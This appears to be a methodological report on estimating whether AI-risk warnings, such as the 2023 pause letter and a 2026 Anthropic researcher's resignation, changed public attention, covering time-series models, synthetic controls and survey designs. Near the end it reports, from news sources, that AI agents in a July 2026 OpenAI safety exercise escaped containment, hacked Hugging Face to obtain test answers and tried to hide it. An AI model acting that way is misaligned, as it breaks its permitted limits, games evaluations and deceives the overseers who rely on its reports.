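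The letters also called for different things. The extinction statement named a priority but no particular policy, so a chief executive could sign it and continue building AI. The pause letter called for a specific halt. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Someone could consistently sign the extinction statement and refuse to sign the other two.

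The July 2026 letter from staff at AI companies has two advantages as evidence. Its signers had employers who might object, so signing was probably riskier for them than adding a name to a public form. An analyst can also calculate the share of each company's staff who signed. The letter came about two months before the Coxon resignation, so the opinions in it belong in the baseline.

People who sign an open letter may have held the opinion for years. The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter, so their signatures can't have been a response to the publicity. To find possible changes of mind, an analyst can match names across letters and look up what each new signer had said before. If 300 of 500 expert signers had signed an earlier letter and another 150 had already warned about AI in print, at most 50 may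 have changed their minds.

Letters also leave no record of the people who read them and declined to sign. Pollsters can fill that gap by asking a sample of people whether they agree with the text. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The list of signers could not have shown that difference. Polling a random sample of AI researchers on the same statement before and after an event would be a far better test than counting names.

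### Why experts signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter what they meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The group included computer scientists, law professors and company heads from five continents.

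Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, some wanted regulators to act, and many wanted the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter the only way to attract the attention it had received. People like him signed to try to shift attention, so their signatures don't show that it shifted.

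Signers often agreed only weakly with the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read it all. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A few shared the fear of human extinction expressed in the letter, including the programmer James Koppel, who opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4. Most were more worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses or the concentration of power in a few companies. The signers shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and needed some regulation.

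The interviews also suggest that many of these worries were not a response to the letter. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, had been concerned for years about how journals and the press promoted AI research. Perilli's fear for jobs was new, but he attributed it to the power of the latest AI systems.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. About three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and those who did may have been the ones with reservations to explain. Most of the interviews also took place about a month after the pause letter appeared, when critics on all sides had attacked it, so some signers may have understated how much they had agreed with it. Even so, several respected experts signed a letter they largely rejected. The number of signatures is therefore a poor estimate of how many experts feared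 extinction, and a somewhat better estimate of how many wanted AI development to slow down.

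## Crediting a change to one event

Many experts signed the pause letter to attract attention to AI, and the news has covered AI more since then, but coverage was already growing before the letter. To credit an event with a change, an analyst has to estimate the counterfactual, which is how the series would have looked without the event. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the analyst has to infer it from something else, such as the series' own past, a similar series that the event didn't affect, or an experiment.

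The analyst also has to say what the comparison assumes would have happened instead. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, note that postponing an event at the last minute is a different counterfactual from never scheduling it. Instead of resigning publicly, Coxon might have stayed at Anthropic or left without posting about it. If Lambert was right that people were already primed to respond to a warning, someone else's might have drawn similar attention a few weeks later. The resignation would then have had a large effect on attention in September 2026 and almost none a year later.

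### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Suppose the number of articles published on AI safety grows by 10% a week. There are 100, 110, 121 and 133 in the four weeks before an event, then 146, 161, 177 and 195 in the four weeks after it. The total rises 46%, from 464 to 679, even though the event had no effect. Comparing the four weeks before and after any other date in the series would show the same 46% rise.

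Collecting data over a longer period makes this error worse. With eight weeks on each side, the false rise would be 114%. The error can also hide a real effect. If coverage were falling by 10% a week, an event that raised it by half would appear to have done almost nothing in a comparison of four weeks on each side.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is a model that compares a series after an event with the continuation of its earlier trend. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise. The usual model is:

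**Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·(time since event)·after + error**

Y is the number of articles in a given week, "time" counts weeks from the start of the series, and "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from the event onwards. In the invented example below, the event happens at week 52.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Level at the start of the series | 60 articles |
| b1 | Weekly growth before the event | 2 articles |
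| b2 | Immediate jump at the event | 50 articles |
| b3 | Change in weekly growth after the event | 3 articles |
| error | Whatever the other terms don't explain that week | varies |

Ten weeks after the event, the old trend would have reached 60 + 2 × 62 = 184 articles. The full model gives 184 + 50 + 3 × 10 = 264, so the estimated effect in that week is 80 articles.

The last term has to count time from the event, and analysts can easily get this wrong. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a correction to their own tutorial on the method because its equation could lead readers to misinterpret the estimates. If the term counted time from the start of the series, b2 would be the gap between the two trend lines at week zero, which in this example is 50 − 3 × 52 = −106. An analyst who read that as the immediate effect would report a large fall instead of a jump of 50.

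The model also has to allow for the shape of the change. Dropping b3 leaves only a step, and dropping b2 leaves only a change of slope, so neither version can describe a spike. The full model also fits a spike poorly. Suppose an analyst fits it to thirteen weeks of data after the spike in the earlier table, which adds 200 articles and halves every two weeks. The result is a jump of about 135 articles followed by a decline of about 14 a week. That line puts coverage below its old level by week ten, when it would only have returned to normal. A term that decays over time would fit much better.

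Analysts should choose the shape of the change they expect before they see the data, because otherwise they can try several shapes and report the one that gives the most striking result. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016) calls this step essential and says researchers often omit it.

They also need to choose the scale. A straight line fitted to weekly counts of 100, 110, 121 and 133 projects a total of 640 for the next four weeks, but continued growth of 10% a week would give 679, so a false rise of 6% remains. Fitting the model to the logarithm of the count removes this error, because steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

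#### Autocorrelation

Neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A long trial or a run of product launches can keep AI coverage high for a month, and those four busy weeks provide much less evidence than four unrelated ones. If *r* is the correlation between one week's error and the next, *n* weeks provide roughly as much evidence as *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) independent weeks. With a correlation of 0.5, a year of weekly data is equivalent to about 17 independent weeks, and the true standard errors are about 1.7 times what a simple regression gives. An effect that seemed to be twice its standard error would be only 1.2 times the corrected one, which could easily arise by chance.

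*Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* models monthly chickenpox cases in the Chinese city of Shengzhou. The researchers tested for autocorrelation, found it, and used the Newey–West correction to widen their standard errors. When the city introduced a second vaccine dose in July 2014, monthly cases fell immediately by 0.754 per 100,000 people (95% interval 0.105 to 1.403), but the trend did not clearly change. Other corrections exist, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) compares six methods on 190 published series.

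The chickenpox model also has separate terms for public health measures that began in January 2020. An analyst could likewise give the pause letter and the extinction statement their own terms, but the two were only about nine weeks apart. If weekly counts varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 articles, the slope over those nine weeks, meaning the average change in the count from one week to the next, would be uncertain by about five articles in either direction.

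#### The choice of window

A short baseline gives a poor estimate of the trend, and the error grows the further ahead the analyst projects it. With the same standard deviation of 20 articles, a trend projected twelve weeks ahead has a standard error of 48 articles if it was fitted to eight weeks of data, and about 7 if it was fitted to 52 weeks.

This calculation assumes that the trend stayed the same throughout the baseline. If growth sped up two months before the event, a long baseline would give a precise estimate of a trend that had already ended. The best protection is to choose two or three windows in advance and report the results for all of them. The weeks should also start on the day of the event. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, so a week starting on Monday would include a day from before the resignation.

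*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified interrupted time series. It modelled the topics of 137,154 Reddit posts and allowed each topic's trend to change slope only at twelve major OpenAI model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The timing is suggestive, but the model allowed the trend to bend only at a release. Releases came about every three months, so one would usually fall within weeks of any real change, whatever its cause. Dai and colleagues say that a causal claim would require a more formal analysis with further checks.

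### Comparison series and synthetic controls

A second data series can help when the earlier trend in AI safety coverage doesn't predict later coverage well. If AI safety coverage and coverage of another topic normally rise and fall together, and the event affects only AI safety coverage, the other topic's coverage can be used to estimate what AI safety coverage would have been without the event.

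The estimated effect of an event can depend on whether the analyst compares changes in amounts or in percentages. Suppose safety articles rise from 100 to 180 a week, while articles on AI and jobs rise from 200 to 300. If safety coverage would otherwise have grown by 50%, as jobs coverage did, it would have reached 150, so the event added 30 articles a week. If it would have grown by 100 articles, as jobs coverage also did, it would have reached 200, so the event reduced coverage by 20 articles a week. Percentages usually make more sense for series that are growing quickly, but the analyst should check which assumption held before the event.

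The hard part is finding a series that shares the AI boom but not the event.

| Possible comparison | Shares the AI boom? | Unaffected by a famous AI warning? |
|---|---|---|
| AI and jobs | Yes | No, because follow-up stories often cover both |
| AI companies' share prices | Yes | Doubtful, because the warning may affect investors |
| Cybersecurity | Partly | Doubtful, because some AI incidents belong to both subjects |
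| Gene editing | No | Mostly |
| AI safety in another country's press | Yes | No, if the warning spreads worldwide |

The result is biased if the event also affects the comparison series. If the event raises safety coverage by 80% and jobs coverage by 20%, the estimated effect is only 50%, because 1.8/1.2 = 1.5. If editors drop stories about jobs to make room for the warning, the comparison series falls and the effect looks too large. The late-2023 analysis of searches for extinction and present harms had a related problem, because it adjusted for general interest in AI, which talk of extinction might have raised.

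A synthetic control is a weighted average of several comparison series. The analyst fits the weights so that the average closely tracks the affected series before the event, and the gap between the two after the event is the estimated effect. For AI safety, the average might combine coverage of cybersecurity (50%), social media regulation (30%) and gene editing (20%). Because the weights are fitted to the data, the analyst has less freedom to pick a comparison that gives the result they want, though they still choose which series to consider.

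To see how large a gap chance alone can produce, the analyst treats each comparison series in turn as if the event had affected it and builds a synthetic control for it. With 19 comparison series, the strongest possible result is that AI safety has the largest gap of the 20. If the event had no effect and each of the 20 series was equally likely to have the largest gap, this would happen one time in 20.

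Synthetic controls work badly for the fastest-growing subject in the news. A synthetic control is a weighted average of other subjects' coverage. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, it can't grow faster than the fastest-growing subject in it. If AI safety coverage is growing by 10% a week and coverage of every unaffected subject by less than 5%, no such average will match it for long. Adding other AI subjects would improve the match before the event, but those are the subjects the event is most likely to affect.

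### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a date on which nothing relevant happened. The analyst runs the whole analysis as if the event had happened then, and should find no effect. In the series that grew by 10% a week, a before-and-after comparison would show a 46% rise on every placebo date, so the analyst would discover the mistake after one test.

Running many placebo dates also shows how unusual the real result is. If the estimated jump is 60 articles at the event, but 50 or more at a third of the placebo dates, the result is unremarkable. The dates have to be far enough apart that their windows don't share weeks, so a year of baseline data has room for only six comparisons with four weeks on each side. With only six, the real event would show the largest jump by chance one time in seven.

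Placebo dates in other years can test for seasonal effects. For the Coxon resignation, the analyst could use the Tuesday after Labor Day in 2024 and 2025. A similar jump in those years would suggest that the end of the summer holidays caused the increase.

Researchers often credit a change in opinion to an event without checking whether opinion was already changing. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, reviewed 44 studies that compared people's survey answers before and after an unexpected event. Only 11 made this check, and only six used placebo dates.

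### Surveys interrupted by an event

The studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed use surveys that happened to be underway when something unexpected occurred, so some people answered just before the event and others just after. If chance determined who answered when, the early group's answers show what the later group would have said without the event. Everyone answers the same questions in the same survey, so this design avoids the differences in wording and method that make AI polls hard to compare.

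Crediting an event with a difference between people interviewed before and after it depends on two assumptions. *Excludability* means that the interview date affects people's answers only through the event. *Ignorability* means that people's opinions are unrelated to when they were interviewed. Ignorability often fails because some people are harder to reach than others. Muñoz and colleagues looked at 21 countries in the European Social Survey, a large face-to-face survey. In 18 of them, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later. Across the survey, older people, less educated people and those outside the labour market tended to answer earlier.

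Suppose a researcher at an AI company resigns halfway through such a survey. The later group would contain more young workers, who might worry more about AI because of their jobs. Concern would rise even if nobody had heard of the resignation.

#### The Charlie Hebdo example

Muñoz and colleagues demonstrated the design with the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015. The European Social Survey interviewed people in France from 31 October 2014 to 3 March 2015. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack than among those interviewed before it.

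The later group was also harder to reach, younger, more educated and less likely to have voted for the governing party than the earlier group. The researchers therefore compared only people interviewed within 20 days of the attack, which removed most of the differences but cut the sample from 1,867 to 310. After they reweighted the groups to match and adjusted for region, the estimated rise was 1.07 points. The later group's weaker support for the governing party would tend to hide a rise in satisfaction, so it is reassuring that the rise remained after the adjustment.

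The table lists the main checks and how many of the 44 published studies used each one.

| Check | What it can reveal | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for differences between the groups | A result that depends on who answered when | 40 |
| Compare the groups' characteristics | Different kinds of people before and after | 33 |
| Use several windows around the event | A result that depends on one choice of dates | 17 |
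| Test outcomes the event shouldn't affect | Another event at the same time | 13 |
| Look for a trend before the event | Opinion that was already changing | 11 |
| Use other years or unaffected places | Seasonal or worldwide changes | 9 |
| Examine refusals and missing answers | An event that changed who takes part | 8 |
| Look for a rise in related problems on "most important problem" questions | Whether people noticed the event | 6 |

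The last check works well for a terrorist attack but poorly for an AI warning, because so few Americans name AI as the most important problem.

#### Using the design for AI

Many AI polls run for so few days that an event is unlikely to fall partway through one. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, for example, took five days. Even a poll that spanned 8 September could miss a moderate effect. With 600 people interviewed before the event, 600 after it and a design effect of 1.7, a share near 50% would have to change by about 7.5 points to stand out from chance. If the event came late in the poll, with 1,100 people interviewed before it and 100 after, the change would have to be nearly 14 points.

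Some people interviewed after an event won't have heard of it, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives the average effect on everyone, including those who missed the news. If concern rises by two points and 40% of people heard about the event, the average effect on those who heard is about five points, provided that the others didn't change. The two-point figure is the right one for claims about the country as a whole.

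Bertoli and colleagues add that an event can change how honestly people answer. After a frightening warning, some respondents may say they are concerned because that seems like the responsible answer. Interviewing the same people before and after the event avoids differences between two groups of respondents, but people may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would hide a real change.

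### Rival explanations

Even a sudden, well-measured change can be attributed to the wrong cause. The hardest case is when another event happens at the same time. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, which happened during France's national holiday, so either could have changed political attitudes. Researchers can sometimes separate events a day apart with hourly data, but not with weekly data. Coverage of a topic could also rise because there was less competing news that week.

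Amodei's reply to Coxon and Senator Sanders's promise of a bill were both reactions to the resignation, so their effects are part of its total effect. But an analyst who includes them can't assume that another resignation would have the same effect, because company leaders and senators might ignore it.

Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a series of AI accidents alone would have added 20 articles a week, and a resignation alone would also have added 20, but together they added 100. The other 60 appeared only because both happened. Removing either cause would have lowered coverage by 80 articles a week, so the two effects add up to 160% of the rise. The resignation and the accidents were each necessary for most of the rise. Lambert's image of a match and dry ground describes this kind of interaction.

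Anticipation can make an effect look too small. The organisers of an open letter approach signers and may brief journalists weeks ahead, so some coverage may appear before the official date. Early coverage raises the baseline and makes a trend fitted to it too steep. One solution is to end the baseline a week or more before the event, though Bertoli and colleagues warn that the longer gap leaves more time for other things to change. This should be less of a problem for a sudden resignation than for a letter, unless colleagues or reporters knew about the resignation in advance.

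Attention can also cause the event. People have good reason to speak out when the public is already paying attention, and a journalist is more likely to pursue a leaked memo when the subject is popular. Muñoz and colleagues describe a partisan newspaper that holds back a scandal until publishing it will do the most damage. If campaigners release a letter when interest in AI is rising fastest, attention will usually be higher afterwards even if nobody reads the letter. Adjusting for the earlier trend helps only if that trend would have continued unchanged without the event. An event whose timing depended on something unrelated, such as the end of an employment contract, gives a cleaner test.

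The final problem is that studies pick famous events, and an event can become famous because coverage happened to rise after it. Suppose 50 researchers leave AI companies with public warnings over several years, and none of the departures affects coverage. Weekly coverage averages 100 articles and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20. The change from the week before each departure to the week after has a standard deviation of 28, so the largest of the 50 changes will typically be a rise of about 64 articles. People will remember that departure as the one that shifted attention, and a standard test of it alone would find a significant effect.

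The analyst should define a class of events without looking at what happened after them. One such class is all public resignations over AI safety, including Leike's, Sharma's and those that attracted little notice. The average change in attention after these resignations estimates the effect of a typical one. If the change after one resignation is much larger than the rest, the test has to account for the analyst having picked the largest of many.

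### Randomising the news

Experiments solve most of these problems because they randomise when or to whom something happens. Researchers can't randomise a famous resignation, but King, Schneer and White randomised the timing of news stories.

For each experiment in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, two to five outlets prepared articles on a shared subject. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no important news on that subject, then flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject. The researchers ran 35 of these experiments across 11 policy areas and counted Twitter posts in each area for six days.

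Because a coin flip determined which week had articles, neither a rising trend nor an editor's timing could systematically favour those weeks. Surprise events could still fall in either week, but their effects would tend to even out over many experiments.

The articles' total effect over the week was 62.7% of one day's volume. The effect was largest on the first day, at about 19%, and had faded to roughly zero by the sixth. Page views of the articles fell by 95.7% over the same period. This is strong evidence of a spike in discussion, but it doesn't suggest a lasting increase.

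The size of the effect, estimated at 62.7% of a day's volume, is much less certain than it looks. To save money, the researchers kept adding experiments only until the result was statistically significant. They say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate, or around 125% of a day's volume.

The results also can't be scaled up to an event like the Coxon resignation, because the researchers chose quiet weeks and none of their 11 policy areas was AI. A few articles in small magazines may have more effect when there is little other news, or a much bigger story may set off a chain of coverage that small ones never produce.

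Extra discussion doesn't necessarily mean that people change their minds. Anand and colleagues ran their four experiments, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, with readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Each experiment had between about 3,300 and 4,300 participants, who saw either true or false news on its topic. The news had a large effect on their factual knowledge but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. None of the experiments covered AI, on which fewer people may have settled opinions. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that people who learn about a danger will also want a new law.

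### Showing people a warning

In an exposure study, researchers ask people about AI risk, show them an article, video or talk, and then ask again. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, did this with seven media items, showing each to a separate group of 50 American adults. The items included Yudkowsky's TIME article and a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

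Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average estimate of AI's chance of causing human extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Participants also named three things that could cause human extinction, and the share whose answers showed greater awareness of AI ranged from around 30% for the two Fox News items to 52% for an item from The Economist.

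The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, but the evidence for this is thin. Groups of 50 are too small for fine comparisons, and the gap between The Economist's 52% and CNN's 48% is only two people. The items also differed in length, format and argument. The Fox News video raised estimates of extinction risk about as much as The Economist's item did.

The study also happens to illustrate the before-and-after problem. Before seeing any item, 12.3% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in a similar study in December 2022. That is a rise of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reported. The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, but the pause letter had also appeared between the two studies, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

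At the Harvard book event that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes before a longer conversation with Kestin and questions from the audience. The 89 participants' average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and six lowered them. The share who agreed with the extinction statement started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%.

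The people surveyed had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were already far more worried than most. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because they left early or lost interest. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, which gave him an interest in the result, though the survey was anonymous.

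Neither study had a control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing a warning. Answering a question about extinction can make people think of new dangers, and participants can usually guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just read about AI destroying humanity will also find it easy to name AI in a list of threats. But the rises were fairly consistent across formats and measures, so a direct warning probably makes many people more worried for at least a few minutes.

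A national effect depends on how many people pay attention to the warning and how long the worry lasts. Suppose reading an article raises the share of people who are concerned by 10 percentage points, 30% of the public reads one, and a quarter of the effect remains after a month. The national rise after a month would be 10 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.75 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 59,000 people in each of two polls. An exposure study can therefore find a large effect while a national poll finds no change, even if neither is wrong.

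The national effect could be larger, because readers talk to people who never saw the article. It could also be smaller, because people outside a study see rebuttals too and may read only the headline, while participants have agreed to give the article their attention. A better study would randomly assign some people to read an unrelated article and question everyone again a month later. It would still need separate data on how much of the public had seen the warning.

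## Two tests: spring 2023 and September 2026

The pause letter and the Coxon resignation each came during a few weeks of heavy AI news. Before crediting either event with a shift in attention, we need to check the dates, because some of what people describe as a reaction had begun before the event.

### The sequence in spring 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
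| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Official date of the pause letter |
| 28 March | The letter reaches the main news outlets |
| 29 March | TIME publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |

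Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) counts the six months from the letter's official date, 22 March, but the public didn't see the letter until about 28 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text to a forum in the early hours of 29 March. Kahn's (2023) news story, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, was online by 6:34 that morning in New York. A model that started the "after" period on 22 March would include six days before the letter was public, which would dilute any effect.

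Some other events in the table helped cause the letter or partly resulted from it. The letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so without GPT-4 there might have been no letter that month. Yudkowsky wrote his article in response to the letter, which he had declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Any attention his article drew is therefore part of the letter's total effect.

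It is less clear whether the letter influenced Hinton's departure. It may have made it easier for him to speak out, but Lichtenberg recalled that Hinton told the *New York Times* he had been revising his estimate of how soon general AI would arrive. That suggests he was responding mainly to the technology.

### The case for the pause letter

*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) is an interview with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, conducted six months after the letter. Tegmark said many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of looking like Luddites, and that his main goal was to make them feel safe talking about it. As evidence of success, he cited Senate hearings and opinion polls, including one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

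Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* made a similar case at about the same time. It credited the letter with helping to normalise deep fears about AI, and reported that voters then told pollsters they were worried, the White House obtained safety commitments from technology companies, and foreign regulators hurried to finish their rules. The institute went further and wrote that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Marcus, who had signed the letter, claimed less in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, giving it "some credit" for the growth in attention to AI policy.

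The institute's version is the easiest to reject. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written in early 2023, found that searches about AI alignment were at a record, roughly four times their level two years earlier, though still about as rare as searches about colonising the moon. At that rate searches double every year, so comparing spring 2023 with spring 2022 would have shown a doubling even without the letter. Over the nine weeks between the letter and the extinction statement, the same trend would have added only about 13%, so it can't explain a sharp spike.

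Tegmark's polling evidence is weak because nobody could have asked Americans about the pause before someone proposed it. Two-thirds support in September 2023 shows that the idea was popular, but not that the letter had changed anyone's mind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) repeats the problem on a larger scale. It lists the letter, the extinction statement and several polls as signs that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising. In one of those polls, conducted by YouGov in 2023, 43% were concerned about extinction. That matches YouGov's figure for November 2023, which was three points lower than in April. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

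Not everyone thought the attention was useful. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's organisers had damaged their credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. The surveys of AI researchers don't settle whether he was right, but they show that the letter didn't make researchers noticeably more worried. The letter didn't slow the companies either. Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun and listed the advances of the following six months.

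### Which series can isolate the letter

ChatGPT is the main rival explanation. Its article was the most read on English Wikipedia in 2023, with 49.5 million views (Fortune, 2023). Few of the available series have readings close enough before and after 28 March to separate ChatGPT's effect from the letter's. Quinnipiac's trend on workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI starts on 24 May 2023 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The poll that Kestin and Soares cite on support for the extinction statement's wording dates from July, so it has no baseline.

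| Series | Readings nearest the letter | Can it isolate the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited | December 2022 and August 2023 | No |
| AI Index, witnesses at hearings | Yearly totals | No |
| YouGov, concern about extinction | From 3 April 2023 | No, nothing before the letter |
| Existential Risk Observatory, AI named as an extinction threat | December 2022 and April 2023 | Only from Hinton and the extinction statement |
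| Ryazanov and colleagues, danger in the news | Six-month averages | Not without a monthly breakdown |
| Google searches | Weekly | From ChatGPT and the May warnings, and roughly from GPT-4 |
| Twitter posts | Daily | From everything except Yudkowsky's article |

The Twitter series is the most useful of these for measuring an immediate effect. It shows a one-day jump in talk of danger on 28 March. The letter almost certainly caused the jump, at least among the technical users in the sample, because GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier and Hinton didn't leave Google for another month.

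The news series might reveal more if someone split it by month. Ryazanov and colleagues found that one type of danger-related language, warnings, took up as much as three times its former share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's launch. About a third of their six-month "after" period came after the letter. Suppose the share of warnings had not changed at all until 28 March, and that articles were spread evenly over the six months. To triple the average, the share in the last third would have had to reach seven times its old level:

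(⅔ × 1) + (⅓ × 7) = 3

A sevenfold rise is large but not absurd, because almost every story about an open letter of this kind uses the word "warn". If most of the rise in the monthly figures came before 28 March, ChatGPT would be the better explanation. As another easy test, an analyst could use Wikipedia's daily page-view counts to check whether views of its article on existential risk from AI jumped on 28 March while views of its ChatGPT article didn't.

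### What the pause letter changed

There is strong evidence that the letter caused a burst of news stories and online discussion at the end of March 2023. It also gave other people something specific to discuss. Within a week, YouGov was asking about a six-month pause in a question that mentioned the letter. Two months later, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, introduced the extinction statement by comparing it with "That A.I. Open Letter", evidently expecting readers to remember it.

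Tegmark's claim that the letter made people feel safe speaking out is plausible, but deserves only low to moderate confidence. In June, Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* named scientists, chief executives, a congressman and a former president of Estonia who had warned of catastrophe. Tegmark's account predicts a wave of warnings like this, but the same wave would occur if many people had been impressed by GPT-4 in the same month. Comparing each speaker's warnings with their earlier statements would help distinguish the two explanations, as would asking the speakers what changed.

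The letter can't be credited with the rise in Pew's measure of concern or the increase in congressional hearings, since ChatGPT alone could explain either. The claim about foreign regulators is even weaker for the EU, which had been working on its AI Act since 2021. There is no good evidence of a lasting increase in fear of extinction, since YouGov's measure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024.

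### The sequence in September 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February and March | Polls start to show majorities against new data centres |
| 16 April | Members of a House subcommittee discuss AI's dangers with experts |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests, and more than 1,000 AI company staff sign an open letter |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI releases Astra |
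| 8 September, early morning | News spreads on X of an AI advance on a famous mathematics problem |
| 8 September, evening | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Colleagues endorse the warning, and OpenAI calls for a national safety law |
| 10 September | News breaks of a bipartisan Senate bill, and a Pentagon official dismisses the warning |
| By 25 September | The leaders of three AI companies support ways to pace development, and President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax |

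The July incident at OpenAI began as a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures about a week apart, and both paused some of their tests, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The staff letter, whose signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

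Coxon posted in the evening, Pacific time, as paddo noted. It was already 9 September in London, so daily data that use Greenwich time will show the event a day late. Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, adds that users of X had spent much of that Tuesday discussing a report, which turned out to be only partly true, that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Daily data on AI posts in general can't separate the two stories, but data on posts about extinction can, because the Navier–Stokes report had little to do with extinction.

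Endorsements came within hours. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* lists others, including Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official whom OpenAI was adding to a board that week. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that senior staff at AI companies tended to be more concerned than junior staff. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed such talk as a "doom loop".

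### Reactions that had already started

Lichtenberg wrote that the political response was faster and more bipartisan than after any earlier warning. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and British politicians proposed a treaty on superintelligence and a ban on out-of-control models. But many of the reactions in Washington had started before Coxon posted.

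| Reaction | What existed before the resignation | What the resignation may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | He announced it on 3 September | Its publicity |
| Senate bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Negotiations, and almost certainly a draft | Its urgency |
| Representative Lori Trahan's call for oversight | The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, to which she pointed | Her timing |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | The July attack on Hugging Face | His timing |
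| Company leaders' support for "pacing" AI | The July staff letter, which used the same word | Leaders' willingness to say it themselves |

The Senate bill is the most important case, and two accounts of it conflict. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, called the bill "in-the-works" and reported that companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. The article appeared before dawn, Washington time, on 10 September, less than a day and a half after Coxon's posts. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited Gold's article but wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

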